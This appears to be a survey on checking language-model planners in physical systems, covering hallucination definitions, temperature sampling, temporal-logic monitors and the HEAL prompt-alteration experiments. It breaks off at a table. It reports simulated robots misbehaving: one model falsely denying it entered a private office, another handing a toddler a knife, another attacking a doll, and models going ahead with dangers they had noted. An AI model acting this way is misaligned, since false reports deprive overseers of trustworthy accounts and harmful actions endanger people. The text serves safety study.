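# Verifying language-model planners in physical systems against hallucination and prompt sensitivity

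## Where language models plan for machines, and how their plans are checked

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next, given the words it has received and, in recent models, images. Engineers now use such models to choose actions for robots, vehicles and power grids. These are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The planner is the component that turns a goal and a description of the surroundings into actions. Unlike a conventional planner, which accepts only the goals that a programmer has provided for, a language-model planner accepts requests in ordinary sentences and can often work out a sensible course of action for one that nobody foresaw.

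This flexibility brings two faults that are rare in conventional control software. A hallucination is planner output that relies on something the surroundings do not support, such as a cup on the table when there is none. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the planner's behavior when someone rewords the same request. How many of these faults a checker can catch before the machine moves depends on where the model sits in the machine and what it outputs.

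### From an instruction to a movement

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and asked it to gather the coffee bags and throw away the cartons of spoiled milk and juice. The robot first walked around the room recording video, depth images and laser scans. OpenAI's Astra model used these recordings to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. That copy and the current camera view together served as the scene description, which is the text, data or images that give the planner information about its surroundings. Other systems reduce the scene to text. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents it as a list of objects and the relations among them, such as is-open(cabinet1) or is-on(rag0, window3).

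A program then assembles a prompt, the full input to the model, from the scene description, the person's instruction and usually a list of available actions. HomeBody's list includes skills such as navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. The model returns a goal or a plan. Li and colleagues use "goal interpretation" for turning a sentence into a formal goal, and "action sequencing" for turning a goal into a list of actions. In the kitchen, a goal could be in(carton2, bin), and a plan for it could be navigate(counter), pick(carton2), navigate(bin), place(carton2, bin). Ordinary control software, or a small neural network built for the purpose, turns each action into joint movements. In HomeBody, this component also reports whether the action worked, so the model can revise its next choice.

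This division of labor follows largely from speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, while current models, even without extended reasoning, answer once every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The controller keeps using the last answer until the next one arrives. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that each answer is based on measurements taken before the model began computing. If someone moves the carton in those few seconds, the plan can be out of date even though perception and the model both worked correctly.

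### The places a language model can occupy

Du and Chan order the positions a language model can take by how tightly it is coupled to the fast control loop, and find that the guarantees weaken as the coupling tightens. The most loosely coupled position is the goal interpreter, where the model only translates. In LLM+P, for example, the model rewrites a problem in a formal planning language and a classical solver finds the steps. The solver's plan is correct for the problem as written, so the main remaining risk is a wrong translation, which a program or a person can check before anything moves.

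A task planner chooses the steps itself. In SayCan, an early task planner, the model proposes skills and a separate learned function filters out those the robot cannot carry out from its current position. HomeBody's model is also a task planner, and its list of steps is text, so it is open to the same kind of inspection.

Language models often make tactical decisions in driving. In LanguageMPC, one of the driving systems in Du and Chan's survey, the model's high-level decisions adjust the settings of a model-predictive controller, an algorithm that repeatedly computes the best control inputs over a short predicted stretch of the future. Language models also act as dispatchers in power systems, where they regulate voltage on distribution networks whose layout changes, or manage grid operations as a team of agents. In both fields, a program can compare the models' settings or orders with limits,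 or test them in a simulation of the road or grid if there is time, though there may be very little time when driving.

A vision-language-action model, such as Google's RT-2, maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. It usually produces no written plan, so a checker has to judge the movements themselves, just before or while they happen. Huh and colleagues describe a common humanoid design with a reasoning model on top, a vision-language-action model beneath it and a whole-body controller at the bottom. Checking the reasoning model's text covers only the top layer.

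The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a new general-purpose language model that writes numerical robot actions as well as plans. In the baseline setup of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the same model receives camera images and the robot's state and returns a few numbers per decision, which give one target position for the robot's hand. A program can test whether that point is within reach and clear of obstacles, but the numbers do not identify the object the hand is going for.

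### What these planners can do now

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but none ended a laundry episode with any items in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every episode of three other tasks, which were playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor.

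A failure rate of 39 in 100 counts a dropped dish the same as a plan for a dish that does not exist, so it is not a hallucination rate. Li and colleagues had already objected in 2024 that a success rate alone hides which ability is missing.

Real robots are harder. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses physical robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model usage. Such figures go out of date quickly, because the leading system's odds of outscoring π0, the best robot model of October 2024, have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

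A language model's skill with text does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always safe. When controlling the robot, the models often misread their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% rate does not estimate how often this would happen in homes. The results are still good evidence that a planner can pass a text-only safety test and then act dangerously when controlling a robot.

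### Why one prompt can yield several plans

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. If the only two candidates are "pick", with a score of 2, and "open", with a score of 1, the software draws "pick" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it draws "pick" almost always.

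Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can change everything after it. A plan that happens to start with the drawer may continue quite differently from one that starts with the carton. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences can remain because servers process requests in varying batches, and the resulting rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

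### The vocabulary of checking

Verification checks whether a plan or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation checks whether the specification matches what people wanted. If the specification is "no cartons on the counter", a robot that throws out the fresh milk along with the sour passes verification, but the specification fails validation.

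Engineers can test a planner before deployment by running it on many prompts and scenes, or check it during operation with a runtime monitor that examines each proposed action or state. Testing leaves time for thorough analysis but covers only the situations that the testers produced. A monitor checks the situation the system is actually in, but it must decide within moments. When it rejects an action, something else must take over, often a simpler, trusted fallback controller. Some designs, such as the DURA-CPS framework, divide the checking among separate roles.

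Many rules for machines concern order and time. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules so that a program can check them. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not": G φ means that φ holds at every step, F φ that it holds at some step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ becomes true, which it must do eventually. The formula

¬reach_in U drawer_open

forbids the hand from reaching into a drawer until the drawer is open. A plan that navigates, opens the drawer and then picks passes. A plan that navigates and picks at once fails at its second step, and the checker can report exactly where. Li and colleagues' benchmark implements "then" and "eventually" but not "always" or "until", which is enough to state household goals and too little for most safety rules. Du and Chan describe a monitor called a safety chip that translates a user's safety constraints into temporal logic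 and vetoes any action that would break them. Its verdicts still depend on the scene description. If perception reports a closed drawer as open, the plan passes and the hand hits the drawer front.

A checker that works from uncertain evidence will sometimes flag a correct output (a false alarm) and sometimes pass a faulty one (a missed detection). Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of faulty outputs it flags. If 20 of 1,000 plans are faulty, a checker with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 18 faulty plans, misses 2 and stops 49 good ones, so nearly three in four alarms are false. Making the checker stricter catches more faults but also stops more good plans. A needless stop delays a kitchen robot, but a car that brakes needlessly on a highway creates a hazard.

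### Why conventional assurance fits badly

Engineers gain confidence in conventional control software by listing its requirements, testing each one and, for the most critical parts, proving that the program meets them. This works because the inputs are known signals with known ranges, and the same input in the same state gives the same output.

A language-model planner takes open-ended language instead. Nobody can list all the ways of asking for a tidy kitchen, let alone pair each with every possible kitchen. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Ransalu Senanayake, a roboticist at Arizona State University, says that the combinations of biases and circumstances that can make a model fail are also far too many to enumerate. The university's researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to search for failures. There is no complete specification either. The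 people in the HomeBody kitchen wanted to get rid of cartons that had gone bad, but no formula in the system defines "bad". An engineer can write down particular prohibitions, such as never carrying a knife toward a child, but can't list everything a household would object to.

In the same article, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, objects that repeating a prompt often does not give exactly the same output, which he says should not happen in safety-critical uses. He calls for a strong fallback and for rules that act at run time. Because outputs vary, a test that finds no faults is weaker evidence than it seems. If one plan in a hundred is faulty for a given prompt, 20 independent runs will all be fault-free about 82% of the time.

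In control theory, an established way to handle an unreliable component is to treat its errors as a disturbance and show that the rest of the system absorbs them. Du and Chan apply this to language models. They write the settings that the model supplies as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error, and they assume a limit on how often large errors occur, P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε). If the underlying controller is stable and responds smoothly to its settings, a bounded error causes only a bounded disturbance at the motors. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. Part of the difficulty is that language models have no guarantee of boundedness or smoothness, so a small change in wording can greatly change the plan.

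The template also suits some errors much better than others. A target speed that is 5% too high is a small δ, which a good controller handles. If a robot throws away the medicine instead of the sour milk, the error has no obvious size as a δ, and the robot can make it while remaining stable.

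## What counts as a hallucination in a plan

A robot that throws away the medicine instead of the sour milk has made a mistake, but whether it has hallucinated depends on the definition. Researchers have proposed several definitions that conflict even in ordinary cases. They differ mainly in what they compare the planner's output with: the scene description, the designer's requirements, physical reality, or progress on the task. That choice determines what information a checker needs and what a published hallucination rate measures.

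### Four definitions

The narrowest definition comes from Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, a study of simulated household robots. Their scene description is a list of objects, each with its current state and the states it could take. The planner turns an instruction into goals for those objects. If O is the set of objects in the scene and S the set of allowed states, an output y for an input x is a hallucination when

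H(x, y) = 1, if some object in y is not in O, or some state in y is not in S

and H(x, y) = 0 otherwise. A program can run this test by looking up names in a list, with no camera and no model of physics.

Reading the formula literally causes two small problems. S contains every state that any object can take, so a goal to open a table would pass because cabinets can be open. The formula also covers every object the output mentions. One model correctly declined to turn on a light that was missing from the scene, and a literal check would flag its refusal for containing the word "light". A checker built on this definition should read only the goals and compare each state with the list for that object.

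Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, a survey, went much broader. For them an output is a hallucination if it breaks a hard constraint, departs from the desired behavior or is completely irrelevant to the task, and could still pass as plausible:

hallucination = (breaks a constraint or undesired or irrelevant) and plausible

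They also suggest what these terms could mean for planning. The constraint is that each subtask must be feasible, and the desired behavior is to maximize expected return, a score for how well the plan turns out. A plan is relevant if no added steps stray from the goal, and plausible if it looks like a reasonable attempt. Developers may use only some of these terms and choose their own measure for each, so two teams can apply the same definition to the same plans and count different numbers of hallucinations.

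The survey defines hallucination broadly because it found that definitions from question answering, which mostly describe fluent text that is false or badly reasoned, miss some of what goes wrong when a model makes decisions. Its examples include robot programs that pick up an object while the robot is already holding one, or ask for help when nobody is near.

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, compare output with the physical world. In their simulated power grid, one program forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a dispatcher, which may be a language model, controls batteries and curtails solar or wind power. A number that any of them states is a hallucination when

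|v − v*| > ε

where v is the stated value, v* the value that physically occurs and ε an operational tolerance. For voltages ε is 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the nominal voltage. For a battery's charge it is 5 percentage points, and for active power 10% of the device's rating. Suppose the dispatcher states that the highest voltage after its action will be 1.040 per unit. If it turns out to be 1.047, the error is within the tolerance. If it turns out to be 1.055, the statement was a hallucination, and it hid a breach of the grid's upper limit of 1.05.

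An action counts in any of four situations:

- It exceeds a device limit by more than the tolerance.
- It leaves a voltage outside the permitted band, although an expert controller could have avoided this from the same starting point.
- The figures that the dispatcher gives to explain it contradict its physical effect.
- Software cannot parse the message.

Because of the comparison with an expert, a violation that nobody could have prevented doesn't count against the dispatcher. The rule about unreadable messages conflicts with the survey's definition of hallucination, which excludes gibberish because it isn't plausible.

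The fourth definition concerns the defense of computer networks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task:

E[T(t+1) | a(0), …, a(t)] ≥ E[T(t) | a(0), …, a(t−1)]

Here a(t) is the action at stage t, and T(t) is the time still needed at that stage if every later action is the best one available. They give two examples from the response to a cyberattack: patching a vulnerability that does not exist, and shutting down a real component that has nothing to do with the attack.

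This inequality accounts for safety only if the designer makes safety part of the task. Otherwise, if a robot waits for a toddler to move when it could have squeezed past, the wait would count as a hallucination because it does not shorten the time remaining. A reckless shortcut would not count as one. The inequality is also hard to check directly, since the effects of an action are seldom known beforehand. Hammar and colleagues instead have the model predict the outcomes of several candidate actions and treat disagreement among the predictions as a warning.

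### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to cases where people's intuitions also tend to differ. Some of these applications are by analogy, because Bahi and Masrur wrote their definition for grids and Hammar and colleagues wrote theirs for networks.

| Case | *HEAL* | Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell | Bahi and Masrur | Hammar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot turns on the shower because there is no washing machine | No | Yes | No | Yes |
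| The plan has "bucket" where the scene description has "pail" | Yes | Only if exact names are a constraint | No, if software can read the message | Only if the robot cannot act on the name |
| A car brakes for an obstacle that its sensors falsely reported | No | Yes | Yes, if the planner states the obstacle's position | Yes, judged by the real road |
| A safe plan drops "in parallel" from the request | No | Yes | No | No, if only the arrivals matter |
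| The stated reason contradicts the action | No | Only if consistency is a constraint | Yes, beyond the tolerance | No |

In the *HEAL* study, a model was instructed to turn on the washing machine in a scene that contained a bathroom and a shower, and it returned a goal in which the shower was on. This passes the test for hallucination because the shower exists and can be on. *HEAL* classes the output as a planning failure without hallucination. It puts in the same category a model that noted that the cat it was supposed to pick up was absent, then set itself the goal of picking up some clothes. A planner could therefore score zero on this measure and still cause damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

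Hammar and colleagues' definition covers the shower, but when a task is impossible, it oddly counts every action as a hallucination. No action can finish the laundry, so the time remaining is infinite before and after anything the robot does. Even telling the owner that there is no washing machine would be a hallucination, unless the designer had listed that as an acceptable way for the task to end.

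"Bucket" is the opposite case, harmless to a human reader but a hallucination under the narrowest definition. The instruction was to leave the soap in the bucket and place the bucket next to the sink. The scene description listed detergent, a pail and a basin. The model's goals correctly put the detergent inside the pail, but then put a "bucket" next to the basin. If the program that receives these goals matches names exactly, it finds no bucket and the robot stalls, but if it can resolve synonyms, the robot does what its owner wanted. It makes sense to count such naming faults separately from invented objects, because a dictionary of synonyms can fix only the naming faults.

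Whether the braking car's plan counts as a hallucination depends on whether a definition judges it against the scene description or the road. The planner was right to brake given the description, which contained an obstacle, but there was no obstacle on the road. The survey by Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell illustrates a very similar event with a different cause, in which the vision-language model itself falsely detects pedestrians and then chooses an improper control action. The two events would look identical to a bystander, but an engineer would replace the sensor in the first case and distrust the model in the second.

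Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, treat bad sensor data as a trigger of hallucination. They remove or distort the readings that a simulated driver receives, and look for decisions that become inconsistent or that consistently lead to critical failures such as crashes. This approach is useful for learning how the whole car behaves when a sensor fails, but less useful for finding out whether the language model invented anything.

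A mission in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the fourth case. Two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel while staying at least a meter apart, but their straight routes cross, and both would reach the crossing at the same moment. The mission has a 20-second deadline. Without it, a planner could send one truck after the other. That plan would be safe, refer only to objects that exist, and get both trucks to their destinations, but it would ignore the requirement to drive in parallel. Only a definition that includes the user's requirements would count this as a hallucination.

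In the last case, a planner might write that the milk is fresh and should stay, then put the carton in the bin. Both objects exist, and if the milk was sour, the action was correct. Bahi and Masrur would count this mismatch whenever it exceeded the tolerance, even if the action was safe. *HalluClear* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computer screens, also includes contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its final action, but excludes valid actions that merely differ from the reference solution. Counting these contradictions makes sense in physical systems because a person who approves plans will often read the explanation instead of simulating the action, and a wrong explanation makes that approval worthless.

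### Faults that resemble hallucination

Sensor errors and an attacker's tampering with measurements both occur before the planner receives its input. Bahi and Masrur distinguish such tampering from hallucination because the attack comes from outside, whereas the agent itself produces a hallucination, from either correct or already corrupted inputs.

Forecast error is harder to separate from hallucination. Bahi and Masrur hold that ordinary forecast error is not a hallucination because it stays within the tolerance. This test considers only the size of the error and ignores its cause. A careful forecast counts as a hallucination if unexpected cloud cuts a solar plant's output by 15% of its rating, and a figure the model made up passes if it happens to land within 10%. The test is reasonable for protecting the grid, since a large error is dangerous whatever its cause, but it can mislead as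 a description of the model's fault.

A robot can also give a false account of what it did. In the simulated-robot tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs despite knowing or suspecting that it had. This is closer to a lie than to a hallucination because the denial contradicted information the model had. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that closes its gripper on empty air, moves across the table and opens the gripper at the destination, as though the grasp had worked. Better perception might fix this fault, but it would do little to prevent the false denial. Comparing the robot's report or movements with a reliable log would expose both.

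A planner can carry out a harmful order while naming only real objects, predicting the results accurately and following the request exactly. RoboHarm tested robot arms with plainly worded dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the task 97% of the time. A hallucination detector is working correctly when it passes a harmful plan with no false claims in it, so something else has to prohibit such plans.

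### What a checkable definition must fix

A program can apply a definition of hallucination only if someone has specified what to compare the output with. The scene description is the easiest reference to use because the program already has it, but it may omit objects that perception missed. If a cup behind the kettle is missing from the object list and the planner mentions it because the user did, *HEAL*'s test flags the cup as a hallucination, even though the plan is fine when compared with the actual kitchen.

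A claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with question answering, includes one set of instructions that tells labelers not to treat absence as contradiction, since a detail missing from the reference may be correct. The same instructions exclude answers that are wrong but vague. Absence is more worrying in a robot's plan because the robot will act on it, for example by reaching for a cup that may not be there. Still, the proper response to absence may be milder than rejecting the plan, as the checker can do when the plan contradicts the list of known objects. If an object is merely missing from the list, the robot can look again.

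The tolerance also needs to be specified. With a voltage tolerance of 0.01 per unit, the dispatcher who stated 1.040 and got 1.047 made an acceptable error. With half that tolerance, the same statement would be a hallucination. Bahi and Masrur acknowledge that their tolerances are operational choices, and they also report how often hallucinations occur naturally when all the tolerances are halved and when all are doubled. Other work would benefit from doing the same. Names have a tolerance as well, although researchers rarely call it that. Accepting "bucket" for "pail" is a decision about how different two words can be and still match.

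Finally, a definition should identify where the error began. Bahi and Masrur call a hallucination "root" if it originates in the agent that states it, and "propagated" if it vanishes when the agent's upstream inputs are replaced by the true values. For the braking car, this means rerunning the planner with a correct description of the road. If it no longer brakes, the error began upstream. The test is straightforward in a simulator, which stores the true values. On a real road, investigators would have to reconstruct them from recordings. A single rerun may also be inconclusive, because language models sample their outputs randomly.

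Once the planner's surroundings, the physics and the task are specified, we can use a fairly general definition: a hallucination is planner output that asserts or relies on something that any of the three does not support. The shower is then a hallucination about the task, the nonexistent dishwasher is one about the surroundings, and the voltage of 1.055 is one about the physics.

### Whether every error is a hallucination

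One objection to broad definitions is that they make "hallucination" a word for any error. In the survey, desired behavior in robot manipulation can mean finishing the task in as few actions as possible, so a robot that takes one needless step has hallucinated. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the term to any physically infeasible movement and to any sequence of movements that fails its test of a successful plan. Under definitions this broad, a hallucination rate is the same as a failure rate. The plausibility condition doesn't narrow the definition much, because nearly everything a current language model writes looks plausible, including its mistakes.

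The definition of hallucination affects both the reported hallucination rate and how effective a checker appears. Suppose that 3 plans in 100 involve an object that does not exist and another 12 take a pointless detour. The hallucination rate is 3% if only nonexistent objects count, and 15% if detours count too. Checking plans against the object list would catch the 3 but none of the 12, so a vendor could say that the same checker catches all hallucinations under the narrow definition or a fifth of them under the broad one.

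Defenders of the broad view can answer that the narrow one leaves out failures that matter just as much. A plan that floods a bathroom does damage even if the shower was on the object list. A designer who checks only for invented objects may also mistake a clean result for a safe plan, which *HEAL* itself warns against.

A broad definition can also keep its categories separate. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of teams of agents in industrial work, defines hallucination very broadly, as any step that is inconsistent with the evidence, with background knowledge or with the agent's role. It then divides hallucinations into five types, including factual ones, which contradict the true data; referential ones, which cite an observation or result that never occurred; and logical ones, which draw a conclusion that does not follow even from correct premises. The work on state hallucination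 separates failures that involve acting on an unachieved state from other failures, so it does not count every error as a hallucination.

This answers the objection for studies that publish the breakdown. Many of the categories need different checkers anyway: an object list for the missing washing machine, a physical model for the voltage, and a formal rule for the two trucks. The objection still holds when a study gives only one number under a broad definition, because a rate of 15% might mean that 15 of 100 plans used a dishwasher that wasn't there, or that 15 sent the robot on an unnecessarily long route around the table.

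## What makes planners hallucinate, and how often

A robot might search for a dishwasher that isn't there because it misread the room, because its owner mentioned one, or because the task called for one. To tell these causes apart, experimenters have to change one part of the prompt and keep the rest fixed, as Chakraborty and colleagues did in *HEAL*. Their hallucination rates use the narrow definition, which includes only objects and states that the scene description does not support.

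### Four changes to a working prompt

They started with prompts from Li and colleagues' household benchmark, which pair an instruction with a list of objects, and altered them in four ways:

- They worked up to three absent objects into the instruction without changing the task. "Find the basket of clothes" became "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave".
- They deleted an object that the task needs, such as the washing machine, from the list.
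- They renamed the objects on the list, so that "soap" became "detergent".
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. A request to do the laundry might then come with a list containing only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

Mentioning a microwave or renaming the soap leaves the task feasible, so the correct goals stay the same. When needed objects are missing, only a refusal or an empty plan counts as correct in the study. This is strict when the soap is missing, since many people would want the robot to wash the clothes anyway, or at least to ask.

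The alterations produced 2,574 prompts, 1,596 set in the VirtualHome simulator and 978 in the BEHAVIOR simulator. The BEHAVIOR instructions mostly spell out what goes where, such as a modem under a table, while the VirtualHome instructions leave more for the model to infer. To write an email, for example, the model must work out that the computer has to be on. The researchers ran the prompts on 12 models, from ones small enough to run on a robot up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

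### Two ways to count invented objects

The study borrows two measures from research on image captions. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the share of the objects in the output that are hallucinated:

C = (hallucinated objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

A second version of CHAIR does the same for states. POPE, or Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, starts from a list of objects known to be absent and asks of each one whether the output mentions it:

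P = (absent objects mentioned) / (absent objects asked about)

Suppose the scene contains clothes, soap and a washing machine, and the altered instruction also mentions a microwave, a dishwasher and a vacuum cleaner. The planner returns these goals:

in(clothes, washing_machine), in(soap, washing_machine), on(washing_machine), closed(dishwasher)

The goals mention four distinct objects, and one of them, the dishwasher, is absent, so CHAIR is 1/4, or 25%. POPE's questions cover the three absent objects, and one gets a "yes", so POPE is 1/3, or 33%. If the planner had added four more real objects to its goals, CHAIR would have dropped to 1/8 and POPE would have stayed at 33%, although the mistake was the same. Chakraborty and colleagues report both measures because CHAIR depends on the length of the output.

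CHAIR and POPE scores can differ widely for the same planner. If ten objects are missing from a scene and the planner mentions one of them along with two real objects, it scores 33% on CHAIR and 10% on POPE. When the researchers swapped the whole scene in BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o scored 31.9% on CHAIR and 9.9% on POPE.

Neither measure gives the share of plans that contain a hallucination. If 1% of mentioned objects are invented, each plan mentions five objects, and errors are independent, about 5% of plans would contain an invented object. Errors tend to cluster in the same plans, so the true share is probably lower.

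### What set the models off

The table shows CHAIR for objects in VirtualHome, in percent, for some of the models. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Scene swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
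| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Swapping the scene usually raised hallucination rates the most. GPT-4o's share of invented objects rose from 1.0% to 36.8% because it kept planning for a room that no longer contained anything the task required. The study's headline figure is an increase in hallucination rates of up to 40 times, but such multiples depend heavily on the starting rate. Llama 3 8B, one of the smallest models, ended slightly worse than GPT-4o, at 38.5%, but its rate rose only tenfold because it started at 3.7%.

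Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, since renaming the objects affected it more than swapping the scene did. The errors from renaming are mostly naming faults, like the "bucket" that should have been a "pail". Some of the errors with absent objects are also mild, even though they count as hallucinations. One instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The model returned the goal of not touching the printer, which a robot would satisfy whatever it did.

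Thinking had mixed effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It helped the model ignore irrelevant objects and use the new names, but when the scene contradicted the task, the share of invented objects was 36.0% with thinking and 18.4% without. In BEHAVIOR, the corresponding rates were 12.6% and zero. This is only one model, but reasoning traces from two small DeepSeek models suggest how thinking could lead to more invented objects. When one of them had to do laundry in a room without a washing machine, it wrote that the machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied".

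Invented states were rarer, as expected, since none of the alterations targeted them. They occurred when a model turned a verb in the instruction into a state, for example by giving a chair the goal state "arranged" even though the chair could only be clean, free, grabbed or occupied.

Outputs that passed the hallucination test were often wrong anyway. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination-free outputs on unaltered VirtualHome prompts, only 28% of the goals it stated were correct, and these covered 68% of the goals it should have stated. These figures hardly changed when the instruction mentioned absent objects. When a needed object was missing, Claude declined or returned an empty plan in just 6% of its hallucination-free outputs. In the rest, it used objects that were present, such as a shower in place of a washing machine.

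The newest of the 12 models came out in April 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would hallucinate today. The comparison between triggers is likely to be a better guide, but it may also have changed, since the order of the triggers differed between models.

### Asking the model to correct itself

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried two ways to repair the faulty outputs of three small models. In the first, they told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to refine the answer. In the second, they listed the invented objects and told the model that the scene did not contain them.

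Naming the absent objects worked far better than a general message. For Qwen 14B, POPE on prompts that mentioned absent objects fell from 73% to 48% after the general message and to 0.3% after the specific one. Swapped scenes were harder to fix. The three models still mentioned 25% to 42% of the absent objects even after the message named them. A program can write the specific message only after comparing the output with the object list. That program could reject the plan instead, which would be safer with these models than asking for another.

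In a separate test, three small vision-language models received the scene as an image, as text or as both. The test covered only instructions that mentioned absent objects, because the other alterations would have required rebuilding the simulated rooms. Gemma 3 12B mentioned 37% of the absent objects when it had only the image, 33% with only the text and 24% with both. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the other two models. A second source of information therefore seems to help, though three small models and one type of prompt are thin evidence.

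### How often this happens without provocation

The experiments mostly measure how planners respond to difficult conditions, and provide much less evidence about how often those conditions occur. The unaltered prompts in *HEAL* come closest to ordinary use. On these prompts, all but one of the models invented 0% to 6% of the objects they mentioned in VirtualHome, and none invented more than 2% in BEHAVIOR. Bahi and Masrur also count unprovoked errors, but in a simulated power grid.

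A household's overall rate depends on how often people ask for something that the scene cannot support. If a fraction q of requests are like this, and both kinds of request lead to plans of similar length, the overall share of invented objects is

r = (1 − q) · r₀ + q · r₁

where r₀ is the share on ordinary requests and r₁ the share on contradictory ones. With GPT-4o's figures of 1.0% and 36.8%, and 2% of requests contradictory, r is about 1.7%. Those few requests would account for over 40% of all the invented objects. If 10% of requests were contradictory, r would be about 4.6%. *HEAL* does not estimate q, which would take records from real homes. It would probably be higher for a robot with poor perception, because every object that perception misses turns an ordinary request into a contradictory one.

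### Failing to see and failing to plan

In *HEAL*'s main experiment, the models were given a list of objects, so they didn't have to recognize anything. A planner with a camera can also go wrong by misreading the image. The cause of an error matters because a better camera or vision model may fix a misreading but won't help a planner that fails to use correct information.

The newest evidence points to planners misreading their surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues moved Claude models from written hypotheticals to a simulated robot, in six situations built to provoke failures. The models behaved less safely with the robot, which the researchers linked to poor understanding of the environment. In some runs, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife. Those runs alone don't show whether it failed to recognize the toddler or the knife, or recognized both and went ahead.

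*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark published a week or two earlier, seems to point the other way. It tested six current models on eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes an innocent instruction dangerous. In one, the robot has to clear away a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task was run in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and the input always contained the clue to the danger. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

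The models took the dangerous action in 14% of the chat runs and 47% of the simulator runs. In 73% of the unsafe runs across all settings, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. Alt concludes that these were not failures of perception.

That conclusion is stronger for the settings where the model gave a single answer. There, it flagged the hazard in 90% of the unsafe runs and failed to mention it in 3%. In the settings where it acted step by step and saw the result of each action, it flagged the hazard in 55% of the unsafe runs and failed to mention it in 32%, which leaves many more possible failures of perception. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the program that classified the answers had less text to work with in the step-by-step settings.

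Individual tasks are more revealing. The table gives the number of unsafe runs out of 60 for three of them.

| Task | Chat, advising a robot | Chat, as the robot | Image | Whole plan at once | Step by step, text | Step by step, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
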